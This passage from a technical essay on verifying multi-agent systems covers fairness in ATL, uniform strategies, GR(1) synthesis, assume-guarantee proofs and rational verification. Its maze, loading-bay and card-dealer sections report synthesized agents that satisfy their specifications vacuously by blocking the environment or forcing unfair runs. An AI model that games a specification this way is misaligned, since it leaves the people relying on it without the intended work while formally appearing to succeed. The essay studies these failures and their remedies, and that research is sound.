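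To exclude this, Alur and colleagues add strong-fairness constraints on the environment, so that it cannot keep sending incorrect acknowledgements forever. Weak fairness would fail for the same reason as with the train, because the sender leaves its waiting state after each incorrect acknowledgement and the environment temporarily cannot send a correct one.

Constraints of this kind need careful wording. In the formal definition, a move counts as taken if some combination of moves that includes it would have led to the same next state. When the scheduler picks the sender while it waits, the state stays the same whatever the environment has chosen, so a correct acknowledgement counts as taken even though none arrived. An environment that sent only wrong acknowledgements would therefore satisfy the constraint as long as the sender sometimes got a turn while waiting. A modeller can prevent this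 by counting the environment's moves only when the scheduler has picked the environment.

A company that runs several AI agents on its platform can therefore vouch for its own scheduler, but not for what another company's agent does with its turns.

### Computing who wins

Without fairness, a model checker can work out what a coalition can force by going backwards from the goal. It starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds every state from which the coalition can force the next state to be in the set, until there is nothing to add. For the train alone and the goal Inside, the first round adds Permitted, where the train can choose to enter. The checker never adds Requesting, because the controller chooses there and has options that lead elsewhere. If the train and the controller form a coalition, the second round adds Requesting and the third adds Outside.

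Fairness makes it harder for the opponents to win, because they must keep the run away from the goal forever while staying fair. Alur and colleagues give an algorithm for the case where only the scheduler is constrained. The description below assumes that the scheduler belongs to the opponents.

The algorithm first adds a counter to each state. The counter waits until the first player has had a turn, then until the second has, and so on. When everyone has had a turn, it shows "done" for one step and starts again. A run is fair exactly when "done" appears infinitely often.

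Two nested loops then find the states from which the opponents can win. The outer loop keeps a set of candidates, which starts as every state except the goal states. The inner loop works backwards from the candidates marked "done" to find the states from which the opponents can force a visit to one of them without passing through the goal. The outer loop removes all other candidates, so each pass in effect requires the opponents to complete one more round of turns. When a pass removes nothing, the opponents can keep completing rounds forever without reaching the goal from the states that remain, and the coalition can force the goal from all the others.

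The client and server from the first section provide a small example if we add a fair scheduler and make the first answer the goal. To check whether the server can force an answer, we treat the client and the scheduler as its opponents. They cannot complete a round without giving the server a turn, and the server will use that turn to answer. The first pass therefore removes every waiting state, so the server can force an answer. When we check whether the client can force one, the server becomes an opponent. It can use its turn in every round to do other work instead of answering. All the waiting states remain, so the client cannot force an answer even with a fair scheduler.

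The computation time depends heavily on the fairness assumption. In the table, n is the number of states, m the number of transitions, k the number of players, w the number of fairness constraints and ℓ the length of the formula. The times leave out constant factors.

| Problem | Time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ATL without fairness | m · ℓ | Polynomial |
| ATL with a fair scheduler only | n · m · k² · ℓ | Polynomial |
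| ATL with weak fairness | m² · w³ · ℓ | Polynomial |
| ATL with strong fairness | m to a power proportional to w, times ℓ | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL* | Doubly exponential in ℓ | 2EXPTIME-complete |

ATL* is a richer logic that can combine temporal operators freely in one question, such as whether a player can force "if there are infinitely many requests, there are infinitely many grants". Verifiers can write fairness directly into such formulas, so ATL* needs no separate fair version. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for them.

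For a model with 1,000 transitions, ten constraints and a formula of length 1, the table gives 1,000 steps without fairness, a billion with weak fairness, and 10³⁰ with strong fairness if the exponent is exactly w. For a fixed number of strong constraints the time is polynomial again, which is a practical reason to assume strong fairness for only a few important decisions. All these figures take the list of states as given, but the number of states is typically exponential in the size of the program that the model describes.

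### A card player who sees only one card

The strategies so far could depend on the whole state, but real agents see only part of it. An agent that cannot tell two states apart must make the same move in both, and a strategy that meets this condition is called uniform.

*Reasoning about Memoryless Strategies under Partial Observability and Unconditional Fairness Constraints* (Busard, Pecheur and colleagues, 2015) combines uniform strategies with fairness. Its example is a card game with one ace, one king and one queen. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen, and the queen beats the ace. The dealer gives the player one card, keeps one and puts the third face down on the table. The player can keep the card or swap it for the one on the table, and wins if the final card beats the dealer's.

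| Player's card | Dealer's card | Card on the table | Winning choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | King | Queen | Keep |
| Ace | Queen | King | Swap |
| King | Queen | Ace | Keep |
| King | Ace | Queen | Swap |
| Queen | Ace | King | Keep |
| Queen | King | Ace | Swap |

A player who could see the dealer's card would win every time, but one who sees only their own card must make a single choice for each card, to keep it or swap it. This gives eight uniform strategies. The player can hold each card in two deals, one won by keeping it and the other by swapping it, so each strategy wins exactly three of the six deals and none can force a win.

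Playing repeatedly does not help, because an adversarial dealer can choose a losing deal every time. Busard and colleagues then require each of the six deals to happen infinitely often, which a dealer who shuffled at random would satisfy with probability 1. Now the player can force an eventual win with any of the eight strategies, even always keeping the card, because the dealer must at some point deal a hand on which the chosen strategy wins.

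All the work in this proof is done by the dealer's fairness, since the player needs neither skill nor information.

Busard and colleagues assume that the members of a coalition share everything they see, both when they choose a strategy and while they carry it out, and they compare the coalition to a single controller that runs the whole group. Agents that cannot communicate during the run may be able to force less, so the verifier would have to use a stricter definition in which each member acts only on what it sees itself.

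Their basic algorithm goes through all the uniform strategies. For each one, it fixes the coalition's moves and works backwards through the model as if the coalition could see everything. It then keeps only the states where the strategy wins from every state that looks the same to the coalition, so the coalition can know it will win.

The difficulty is the number of strategies. *Reasoning about Strategies under Partial Observability and Fairness Constraints* (Busard, Pecheur and colleagues, 2013), an earlier version of the work, gives an upper limit. The limit is each agent's number of actions raised to the power of its number of local states, multiplied across all agents. One agent with two actions and 20 local states has up to 1,048,576 strategies.

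Partial observation adds more computational complexity than this kind of fairness does. With full observation, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time when fairness constraints are added. If agents see only part of the state and have no memory, it requires a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems, with or without fairness constraints. If they see only part of the state but can remember everything they have seen, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it in every case.

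### Winning by preventing every fair run

Under the definition that Busard and colleagues use, the player can force an eventual win against the fair dealer. But the dealer can also "force" the player never to win by dealing the same hand forever, whether or not it is a losing hand. Every resulting run is unfair, so the statement "the player never wins on any fair run" is vacuously true because there are no fair runs left.

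The cause is visible in the formula that the 2013 version of the work uses to compute where a coalition can keep a property p true forever. The answer is the largest set Z of states that satisfies

Z = (states where p holds ∪ states where the coalition can prevent every fair run) ∩ states from which the coalition can force the next state to be in Z

Without fairness, the first bracket would contain only the states where p holds. With fairness, it also contains a second group, the states from which the coalition can prevent every fair run. Since p has to hold only on fair runs, the requirement is trivially met when there are none. The formula matches the definition exactly, but if p is never true, the result is this second group of states, where the coalition counts as able to force p even though p cannot hold.

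The same thing can happen to the train if a modeller replaces the constraint on the controller with the unconditional one that the state Permitted occurs infinitely often. The train can then "force" its entry by staying outside forever. It never asks for permission, so it never gets any, and no run is fair. A tool that returned this strategy would have proved the property, even though a train following it never enters.

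When a fairness constraint applies to states, no particular player has to satisfy it, so a coalition can violate it and still benefit from the assumption. Fair ATL avoids this problem by constraining the moves of particular players. If the dealer's moves were constrained, for example, the dealer could use only strategies that keep dealing every hand. The coalition also cannot make its opponents unfair, because they can always make the required move when it becomes available.

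Busard and colleagues discuss three ways to deal with such vacuous wins:

- The tool can warn the user whenever the coalition is able to prevent all fair runs. This is easy, because the algorithm computes those states anyway.
- The definition can admit only strategies that leave at least one fair run. The dealer then has no strategy that stops the player from winning.
- The definition can require that every run under the strategy is fair and satisfies the property. This makes the coalition responsible for everybody's fairness, and the card player would lose, because the dealer can always choose to be unfair.

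They keep their original definition because it treats fairness as an assumption about the environment. It seems that a tool should at least give the warning. A related fault occurs when software generates a controller from assumptions and guarantees, and the controller meets its specification by making its environment break the assumptions.

### Memory

In ATL without fairness, a player who can force a goal can do so by looking only at the current state. Fair ATL sometimes requires memory, though a finite amount is enough. In a small example from Busard and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between going left and right, and a run is fair only if it visits both sides infinitely often. An agent without memory makes the same choice every time and never visits the other side, so the agent has to remember where it went last to make the run fair.

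ATL normally lets opponents do anything, even react to facts they could not see or remember. *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit* (2018) instead restricts every player, including opponents, to a fixed type of strategy based on what that player can see and remember. This excludes some unrealistic opponents, but it can conflict with a fairness assumption. For example, a card dealer without memory faces the same state before every deal, so it deals the same hand each time. If we assumed both that the dealer had no memory and that all six deals occurred infinitely often, no runs would remain, and we could prove anything.

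### Agents without a common clock

In a concurrent game structure, all players move at each tick of a common clock. Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk (2020), in *Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents*, study agents that have no such clock and interact only through shared events, which happen when all the agents involved choose them. They report that their earlier definition of strategic ability for such systems was faulty. It ignored finite runs, so it counted some plainly losing strategies as winning and some plainly winning ones as losing. They had also misinterpreted a fairness assumption about concurrent events.

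Their example of a conference planned during an epidemic shows how finite runs arise. The general chair and the organising chair have to decide together whether to meet on site or online. If one chair's strategy is to choose "on site" and the other's is to choose "online", neither event can happen and the system stops. A definition that considers only infinite runs ignores this deadlock. As with the dealer, a coalition can then appear to succeed because the definition leaves out the runs in which it fails.

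Jamroga and colleagues repair the definition by adding silent steps to the model, which allow a run to continue when nothing else can happen. They also distinguish the agent that chooses between shared events from the agents that go along with the choice, and propose fairness conditions suited to this distinction. They prove that partial-order reduction, which avoids exploring many orderings of unrelated events, still works after these changes. *STV+Reductions* (2023) describes a verification tool that uses this reduction for agents with partial observation. One of the tool's examples is a version of the train and gate controller with several trains.

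### How large a game can a computer check?

Busard and colleagues measured running times on larger versions of the card game and on a game based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji, a general who races his horses against his king's. Tian Ji does not see which horse the king will run. The fairness assumption is that the king uses every possible order of his horses infinitely often. In both games, they checked whether the player with limited information can force an eventual win, and found that the player always can.

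| Game | States | Time with full observation | Time with partial observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cards | 28 | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 5 cards | 326 | 0.8 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 7 cards | 2,696 | 2.5 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 9 cards | 18,442 | 31 seconds | Over 30 minutes |
| 3 horses | 61 | 0.2 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 4 horses | 409 | 1.7 seconds | Over 30 minutes |

The last column shows results for the basic algorithm, which checks every uniform strategy even though they all win in these games. Busard and colleagues also tried removing moves that could not be part of any winning strategy before listing the strategies. This made no real difference here because there were few such moves. It did help with a more selective question, whether a player who holds the lowest card can keep it, cutting the time with seven cards from over two minutes to under two seconds.

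These times come from a prototype, and Busard and colleagues meant them only for comparing the algorithms with each other. Busard developed better methods in his doctoral thesis, *Symbolic model checking of multi-modal logics* (2017). One considers only the part of a strategy that matters from the starting state and stops as soon as it finds a winning strategy. Another builds winning strategies backwards from the goal. He compared them with methods by other researchers that represent many strategies at once, and found that the fastest method depended on the situation.

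## Proofs from assumptions: agents that rely on one another

The train in the last section could guarantee its entry only if the controller was strongly fair. Many specifications have this form, A ⇒ G, where A is an assumption about the environment and G is the agent's guarantee. The implication fails only on runs where A is true and G is false.

A computer can check an existing agent against such a specification. It can also construct an agent that meets the specification, which is called synthesis. A synthesis tool treats the specification as a game between the agent and its environment, and either returns a winning strategy, which becomes the agent's controller, or reports that none exists. The tool has only the formula to work from and accepts any strategy that makes it true. For a specification such as "assuming that parts arrive, ship the orders", that can include strategies an engineer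 would know the customer doesn't want.

### The GR(1) form

For arbitrary temporal-logic formulas, synthesis can take time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Doubly exponential functions grow absurdly fast: for a length of 10, 2 to the power 2¹⁰ already has 309 digits. Many tools therefore accept only a restricted form called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. *Spectra* (2019), which presents a language for such specifications, lists three kinds of condition that they may contain, for the environment and for the agent: what holds at the start, what holds at every step, and what happens infinitely often. The last kind gives GR(1) its characteristic formula:

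(GF a₁ and … and GF aₘ) ⇒ (GF g₁ and … and GF gₙ)

A generalized reactivity(1), or GR(1), specification requires that if each of the events a₁ to aₘ happens infinitely often, then so does each of g₁ to gₙ. According to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), the "1" means there is only one such implication, and "generalized" means each side may list several conditions.

Each assumption GF a is an unconditional fairness assumption. Weak fairness also has this form, because it can be written as GF(unavailable or taken). Strong fairness generally can't be written this way, so the assumption that got the train past the controller can't go directly on the left-hand side.

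The restriction makes a fairly simple algorithm possible. The agent works on its guarantees in turn. According to *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024), the algorithm looks for states in which the agent can do one of the following:

- satisfy the current guarantee and go on to the next
- move closer to satisfying it
- wait for one of the assumed events, possibly forever

Three nested loops compute these states by working backwards through the model, much like the two loops for games with a fair scheduler. The number of backward steps is at most quadratic in the number of states, so a model with 1,000 states needs at most about a million steps for each pair of an assumption and a guarantee. But 20 yes-or-no variables already give more than a million states.

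### The agent that blocks the loading bay

Consider a factory with one loading bay. A supplier needs the bay to unload parts, and a shipping agent needs it to load finished orders, which the factory cannot make without parts. The specification is

GF parts arrive ⇒ GF an order leaves

| What happens forever | Do parts keep arriving? | Do orders keep leaving? | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier delivers and the agent ships | Yes | Yes | Met |
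| The supplier delivers but the agent does not ship | Yes | No | Broken |
| The supplier stays away | No | No | Met |
| The agent leaves its own truck in the bay | No | No | Met |

The third row is what the designer intended, since the agent isn't at fault for a missing supplier. But the formula gives the same result for the fourth row, where the agent makes its own assumption false by blocking the bay. The agent then needs to do nothing more to satisfy the formula. It wins vacuously, like the card dealer who deals the same hand forever.

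Real tools produce such controllers. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) demonstrate this in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* with a robot in a small maze. The maze has two rows of three cells, with walls between the rows except in the middle column. The robot has to visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. It shares the maze with a second robot, the "obstacle", which the specification assumes visits the other two corners infinitely often. The two robots can never be in the same cell.

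The sensible strategy is to wait until the obstacle has passed through the middle and then go through. Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool, and got a different strategy. The robot waits until the obstacle reaches the upper row, drives into the lower left corner, which the obstacle needs to visit again, and stays there. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot parks in the middle of the maze instead. In both cases, the robot gives up its own goals but formally meets the specification.

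The algorithm allows this because it lets the agent wait forever for an assumed event, even if the agent itself is preventing it. Blocking is also often the simpler plan. In the smallest maze, the blocking controller had 10 states, while a controller that let the obstacle through had 46.

### Assumptions that the agent cannot make false

One remedy is to word the assumption so that only the supplier can break it. For the loading bay, it is enough to assume weak fairness, meaning that if the bay stays free from some point on, parts arrive infinitely often. If the agent blocks the bay forever, the assumption still holds because the bay doesn't stay free, but no orders leave, so the agent violates the specification, as intended. The agent therefore has to leave the bay free until parts come. Under strong fairness, it could close the bay every night, since parts would still have to arrive.

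In *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023) call an assumption implementable if the environment has a strategy that makes it true whatever the agent does. "Parts arrive infinitely often" is not implementable, but both fairness versions are. They also require an assumption to be sufficient, meaning that it lets the agent win from every state where the two sides could win together.

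Their third requirement is that the assumption be permissive, meaning it excludes no run on which the agent reaches its goal. In their example game, the agent wants play to stay in states 1 and 2 from some point on, while the counterparty wants it to stay in state 1. The agent could assume that the counterparty moves from state 1 to state 2 infinitely often if play visits state 1 infinitely often. This assumption is sufficient and implementable, but a counterparty that complied could never reach its own goal. It would be enough to assume that the counterparty takes the exit from the two states only finitely often, and both sides could then reach their goals.

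Anand and colleagues compute such assumptions automatically. They build them from three kinds of condition on the counterparty's moves:

- It never takes a certain move.
- It takes a certain move only finitely often.
- If it is infinitely often in a position to take a move from a certain group, it takes some move from the group infinitely often.

The last condition is strong fairness, with the group of moves as the task. For some goals, it has to hold only in runs that visit certain other states infinitely often. The computation takes time at most proportional to the fourth power of the number of states.

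An older approach, *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), looks for a minimal assumption, which restricts the environment as little as possible while still making the game winnable. Finding one is NP-hard, so Anand and colleagues gave up minimality for permissiveness. On 230 games from a synthesis competition, their tool needed 65 seconds on average and always found an assumption. GIST, an earlier tool, ran out of its one-hour limit on 59 of the games and failed to find a sufficient assumption on another 20. (Anand and colleagues had to write their own version of GIST, because the original was no longer available.)

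They also tried the tool on an arbiter that lends one resource to two clients. No arbiter can serve both if a client may keep the resource forever. The usual hand-written assumption requires a client to release the resource eventually and forbids a waiting client from withdrawing its request. The tool took 0.01 seconds to compute a similar assumption that restricts the clients less.

### Agents that leave the assumption possible

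Majumdar and colleagues keep the original assumption but require the agent's strategy to be non-conflicting. A strategy is non-conflicting if, after every finite beginning of a run, the environment can still continue the run in a way that satisfies its assumption. This is the feasibility condition from the second section, applied to the runs that the agent's strategy allows. An agent that blocks the loading bay forever violates this condition, because no continuation lets the parts arrive.

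The condition depends on what the environment could have done instead, so it cannot be a condition on single runs, and no rewording of the GR(1) formula can express it. The algorithm therefore has to change. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth nested loop, which leaves the theoretical limit on the number of backward steps quadratic in the number of states. In practice it cost them time and larger controllers:

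| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 second | 1,401 states, 8 seconds |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

Every controller in the middle column blocks the obstacle. Majumdar and colleagues remark that a controller's speed and size don't matter if it wins only by making the assumption false. When they let the obstacle jump over the robot, so that blocking no longer worked, the standard algorithm produced large controllers too, with 3,926 states for the 3 × 20 maze, compared with 6,000.

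Non-conflicting agents can still be unhelpful. An agent only has to leave the environment some way to fulfill its assumption, and the environment has to take whatever way is left open. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, an obstacle must recharge its battery in the lower left corner before it can go on to the upper right. If the model leaves out the battery, the synthesized robot may block the way to the charger while keeping the way to the upper right open. A shipping agent that frees the bay for one minute a month is also non-conflicting if the model allows the supplier to arrive in that minute.

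### An assumption can be convenient and false

When no strategy meets a specification, tools can suggest new assumptions. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) presents an algorithm that analyses a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to make every agent fail, and proposes assumptions that rule it out. These assumptions repair the specification, but the only evidence for them is that the proof requires them.

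*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* shows what can go wrong. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports that the developers of a toy forklift assumed that its distance sensor would show a clear path as soon as it turned:

G(turning ⇒ the sensor is clear at the next step)

They inspected the synthesized controller and found nothing wrong with it. When they ran it, the forklift turned and stopped in a corner of the room, where the sensor still faced a wall.

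This assumption applies at every step, so one sensor reading was enough to refute it. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of such conditions, in which the agent must follow its rules at a step only if the environment has followed its own rules up to that step. The forklift therefore had no obligations after the first bad reading. An assumption that something happens infinitely often would have failed less visibly, since no log can refute it.

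### Dividing a proof between agents

If one company builds both the shipping agent and the supplier's agent, it doesn't have to take the assumption on trust. It can prove separately that the shipping agent works if A holds, and that the supplier's agent makes A true. Verifiers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) states the basic rule for two programs M₁ and M₂ that run together and a required property P:

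1. M₁ together with A satisfies P.
2. Everything that M₂ can do is also something that A allows.
3. Therefore M₁ together with M₂ satisfies P.

Suppose a run of M₁ and M₂ violates P. By the second premise, A allows M₂'s part in that run, so M₁ together with A could produce the same violation. This contradicts the first premise.

The rule saves work when A is much simpler than M₂. Two programs with 10,000 states each can have 100 million states together, but if ten states are enough to describe A, checking the first premise involves at most 100,000. The rule is also complete, meaning that a suitable A exists whenever P holds. However, the proof uses M₂ itself as A, so completeness doesn't guarantee that a small assumption exists.

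The first premise concerns only the agent and the assumption, so the agent's developers can check it themselves. They need the counterparty's code, or a proof from whoever has it, to check the second.

### When two agents wait for each other

In the basic rule, M₁ relies on M₂ but not the other way round. Agents that trade usually rely on each other. Suppose a buyer's developers prove that their agent pays if the goods arrive, and a seller's developers prove that their agent delivers if the money arrives:

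Buyer: F delivered ⇒ F paid
Seller: F paid ⇒ F delivered

These two conditional claims do not together imply that the trade takes place. Suppose the buyer's program waits for the goods before it pays, and the seller's program waits for the money before it delivers. Then neither ever acts, and both claims are true because their conditions are false. Fairness assumptions do not rule this out, because they apply only to actions that are available, and here neither payment nor delivery ever becomes available.

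Circular reliance is sound for safety properties if each agent relies only on the other's past behavior. Suppose each of two agents sends no malformed message at a step if the other has sent none at any earlier step. If a malformed message ever appeared, there would be a first step at which one did. The agent that sent it would have received only well-formed messages before then, so it would have violated its own guarantee. Hence no malformed message ever appears. This argument depends on there being a first violation, and the failed trade has none because at every step the payment could still arrive later.

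For liveness, the usual solution is to put the promises in an order that starts somewhere. If the buyer and the seller trade in instalments, their promises could be:

- The buyer makes the first payment unconditionally.
- The seller delivers each instalment after receiving the payment for it.
- The buyer makes each later payment after receiving the previous instalment.

Each agent still depends on the other, but every promise depends only on an earlier one. By induction, the buyer pays for every instalment and the seller delivers every one. However, one agent has to go first, and the buyer could lose the first payment to a dishonest seller.

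*Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) traces how researchers dealt with circular dependencies in liveness proofs. Pnueli used well-founded induction, in which every chain of dependencies must end. Stark's rule applies to sets of liveness promises without circular dependencies, and McMillan later found a rule for circular reasoning about liveness. *TaDA Live* (2019), a logic for proving that concurrent programs terminate, arranges liveness promises in layers so that arguments that depend on each other can be combined soundly.

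Similar rules exist for systems with random steps. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) gives ordinary and circular rules for models in which some probabilities are left as unknown parameters. One of its lemmas is that a fair strategy for the whole system remains fair when restricted to a component. Without such a result, a proof that assumes fairness in a component might not apply to the system that contains it. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) also gives a circular rule for models with uncertain probabilities.

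### Dividing a proof about strategies

Verifiers can split questions about what a coalition can force in a similar way. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, propose a scheme for agents that see only part of the state. Each member of the coalition gets its own goal and its own assumption about its surroundings. The scheme has two premises:

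1. Each member can force its own goal, whatever its surroundings do within the assumption.
2. The agents near each member, those linked to it by at most k steps of interaction, satisfy the assumption.

The coalition can therefore force all the goals together. The assumption is a small model of the surroundings, and it can express fairness directly by requiring that certain states occur infinitely often.

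They tested the scheme on a voting model with several voters and one coercer. Each voter chooses between two candidates and decides whether to show the coercer her vote. The coercer then either punishes her or refrains. They checked whether the first voter can ensure that she is punished only if she votes for candidate 1. Their assumption used a simplified coercer who waits only for this voter's report.

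| Voters | States in the whole model | Time | States with the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | Under 0.1 seconds | 161 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 12,200 | 0.8 seconds | 1,127 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 279,000 | 30 seconds | 7,889 | 0.5 seconds |
| 5 | 6.4 million | Over 2 hours | 55,200 | 8 seconds |
| 6 | Not finished | Over 2 hours | 386,000 | 135 seconds |
| 7 | Not finished | Over 2 hours | Not finished | Over 2 hours |

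The times are for an approximate method, which gave a definite answer whenever it finished. A simple search for a strategy took less than 0.1 seconds on every model in the table that it could handle.

Each additional voter multiplies the size of the whole model by 23 and the size of the model with the assumption by 7. Both grow exponentially, which is why the scheme could handle only two more voters. The question is also easy because the voter can always succeed by voting for candidate 1. The figures therefore mostly measure the savings from a smaller model and provide little evidence about goals for which a good strategy is hard to find.

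The proof still needs an assumption, which *STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022) generates automatically. The tool combines the agents close to a given agent, then removes every detail that this agent cannot observe. On the voting model, the automatic assumptions led to the same numbers of states as the hand-written one. The tool ran out of memory on the whole model with four voters, but with assumptions it handled five voters in 11 seconds.

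### Abilities that do not divide

Some coalitions can force a goal that their members cannot force separately. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) shows this with two trains that share a tunnel. A controller turns the light green for one waiting train at a time, and back to red when that train has passed through.

Together, the trains can ensure that each uses the tunnel infinitely often if each train, after leaving the tunnel, returns to the queue only while the light is green for the other. Either train can follow this rule alone, and doing so ensures that the light is green for the other train infinitely often. But neither train can ensure its own passage alone, because if the other doesn't follow the rule, the controller might let that other train through every time. No assumption that the surroundings actually satisfy rules this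 out.

The first scheme is therefore incomplete. It can prove that the light turns green for each train infinitely often, by making each train responsible for the other's light, but it can't prove the equally true claim that each train uses the tunnel infinitely often.

A second scheme allows groups of members to choose their strategies together. It is complete, but in a weak sense, because one may always put the whole coalition into a single group and go back to the original problem. Mikulski and colleagues tried both schemes on robots that carry packages through a factory:

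- In the first experiment, the robots had to keep their batteries from running out until at least one package was delivered. With three robots, three locations and three units of energy, the whole model did not fit into memory. The first scheme answered in 58 seconds.
- In the second, the robots had to work in pairs. The whole model did not fit into memory with four robots, while the second scheme found a strategy for six in 0.36 seconds and ran out of time with eight.

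The first scheme also helps with the undecidable case, in which agents remember everything they have seen. It reduces the problem to decidable questions about individual agents, though it can't answer every verification question.

Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski (2025) extended their approach to agents in random environments in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*. They use a probabilistic version of ATL, which can express that a coalition can force a property with at least a given probability. The old scheme did not carry over directly, so they propose three new ones. They also propose two schemes that rely on a new logic for stating that a coalition can achieve *at most* a given property, whereas ordinary ATL states what it can achieve at least. They prove that the schemes are sound and discuss their completeness, but they present no experiments,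 and the earlier voting and robot results don't show how much computation the probabilistic version needs.

### Small violations, small losses

In all these methods, an assumption either holds or fails. Suppose a shipping agent's specification requires orders to leave on time every day, provided that parts arrive on time every day. After one late delivery of parts, the agent meets this specification whatever it does, even if it stops working.

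Murano, Neider and Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, replace true and false by five degrees. For the statement "parts arrive on time every day", they are, from best to worst:

| Degree | When do parts arrive on time? |
|---|---|
| 1111 | Every day |
| 0111 | On all but finitely many days |
| 0011 | On infinitely many days, but also late on infinitely many |
| 0001 | On at least one day, but only finitely many |
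| 0000 | Never |

An implication is now fully true only if the guarantee holds to at least the same degree as the assumption. If parts are late on finitely many days, orders may also be late on finitely many days, but from some day on the agent must always be on time. The resulting logic, robust ATL, can also express fairness, which plain ATL cannot. Murano and colleagues prove that checking a model against it takes polynomial time, as it does for ATL.

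The degrees are coarse, so a supplier that is late for the first million days and punctual from then on still gets the second-best one. One late delivery in a log rules out the best degree and one punctual delivery rules out the worst, but a finite log can't distinguish the three in between. An agent can also still win vacuously under robust ATL. If it blocks the loading bay from the first day, parts never arrive and orders never leave, so both sides of the implication have the worst degree and the implication is fully true.

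### Counterparties with goals

Rational verification bases its assumptions about a counterparty on that agent's goals, which fairness assumptions ignore. In *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) give each agent a goal written in temporal logic and assume that the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent whose goal fails could achieve it by changing only its own strategy. The verifier then checks whether a property holds on some or all of the runs that equilibria can produce.

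In the buyer and seller example, suppose the buyer's goal is F delivered and the seller's is F paid. If each waits for the other, neither achieves its goal. But the buyer could achieve its goal by paying first, since the seller would then deliver. Mutual waiting is therefore not an equilibrium, so rational verification excludes the run that made the two conditional proofs insufficient.

The trade can still fail in equilibrium. If the buyer never pays and the seller never delivers, regardless of what the other does, neither can improve its result by changing its strategy alone. The trade therefore takes place in some equilibria but not all, so a cautious verifier can't guarantee it.

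Some games have no equilibrium, so any property holds vacuously in "every" equilibrium of those games, as with the vacuous wins. EVE, the tool that Gutierrez and colleagues built, can check whether an equilibrium exists. This problem is 2EXPTIME-complete even when every agent sees the whole state, which makes it as hard as checking ATL*. With partial information and more than two players, it is undecidable. Gutierrez and colleagues call Nash equilibrium a natural starting point and do not claim that it is the only reasonable definition of rational behaviour. Other definitions would exclude different runs.

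The methods differ greatly in how much a verifier has to know about a counterparty, beyond the moves it can make:

| Method | What the verifier must know |
|---|---|
| GR(1) synthesis | Which events the counterparty brings about infinitely often |
| Non-conflicting synthesis | That it does so whenever possible, in whatever way the agent leaves open |
| Assume-guarantee reasoning | Enough about its workings to prove that it satisfies the assumption |
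| Robust ATL | Which assumption it is supposed to satisfy, but not how well it does |
| Rational verification | Its exact goal, and that it plays its part in an equilibrium |

A published protocol can list the moves available to an agent, but the goal of another company's agent is much harder to find out, particularly in a negotiation, where the owner has good reason to keep it secret. Even if the goal were known, a proof about a language-model agent would also need experiments showing that the agent pursues that goal rationally.

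## Proofs with probabilities: other agents as random choosers

A developer who does not know the goal of another company's agent may still know how often that agent accepts requests. If it accepted 100 of the last 1,000, the developer can model each answer as random, with a 0.1 probability of acceptance. A proof about this model can give the probability of success and the expected wait, which fairness assumptions can't provide. But the developer has to assume that the probability stays the same from one request to the next.

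### Random outcomes and schedulers

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states with one or more actions available in each. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A scheduler chooses the action, and its choice may depend on the whole history and may be randomized. Once the scheduler is fixed, every set of runs relevant to verification has a definite probability.

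Suppose a client is waiting for a server. The scheduler can choose "other work", which leaves the client waiting, or "try to answer", which has three possible outcomes:

- With probability 0.7, the answer arrives.
- With probability 0.2, the network loses the message and the client keeps waiting.
- With probability 0.1, the server crashes and never recovers.

The lowest probability of an answer over all schedulers is 0, because a scheduler can choose other work forever. Adversarial choice therefore causes the same trouble as before, and verifiers again turn to fairness. A scheduler is fair if its runs are fair with probability one. Under weak fairness towards "try to answer", the server keeps trying until it answers or crashes. If q is the probability of an answer, then

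q = 0.7 + 0.2q, so q = 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875.

Every fair scheduler gives this value, so the minimum over fair schedulers is 0.875. If messages could still be lost but the server could not crash, the minimum would be 1.

"With probability one" is slightly weaker than "on every run". A run in which the network loses every message is possible, but all such runs together have probability zero. Vardi (1985) worked on automatically checking whether a property holds with probability one under every scheduler. Baier and Kwiatkowska (1998) extended methods for checking probability bounds to cover fair schedulers.

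The modeller decides which choices are random and which the scheduler makes. Message loss on a noisy network can count as random, but a cautious modeller will let the scheduler choose whether another agent refuses unless there is good evidence that the refusals are random.

### When the exact probabilities do not matter

In a system with finitely many states, a verifier can often prove that something happens with probability one without knowing the probabilities, as long as they are positive and fixed.

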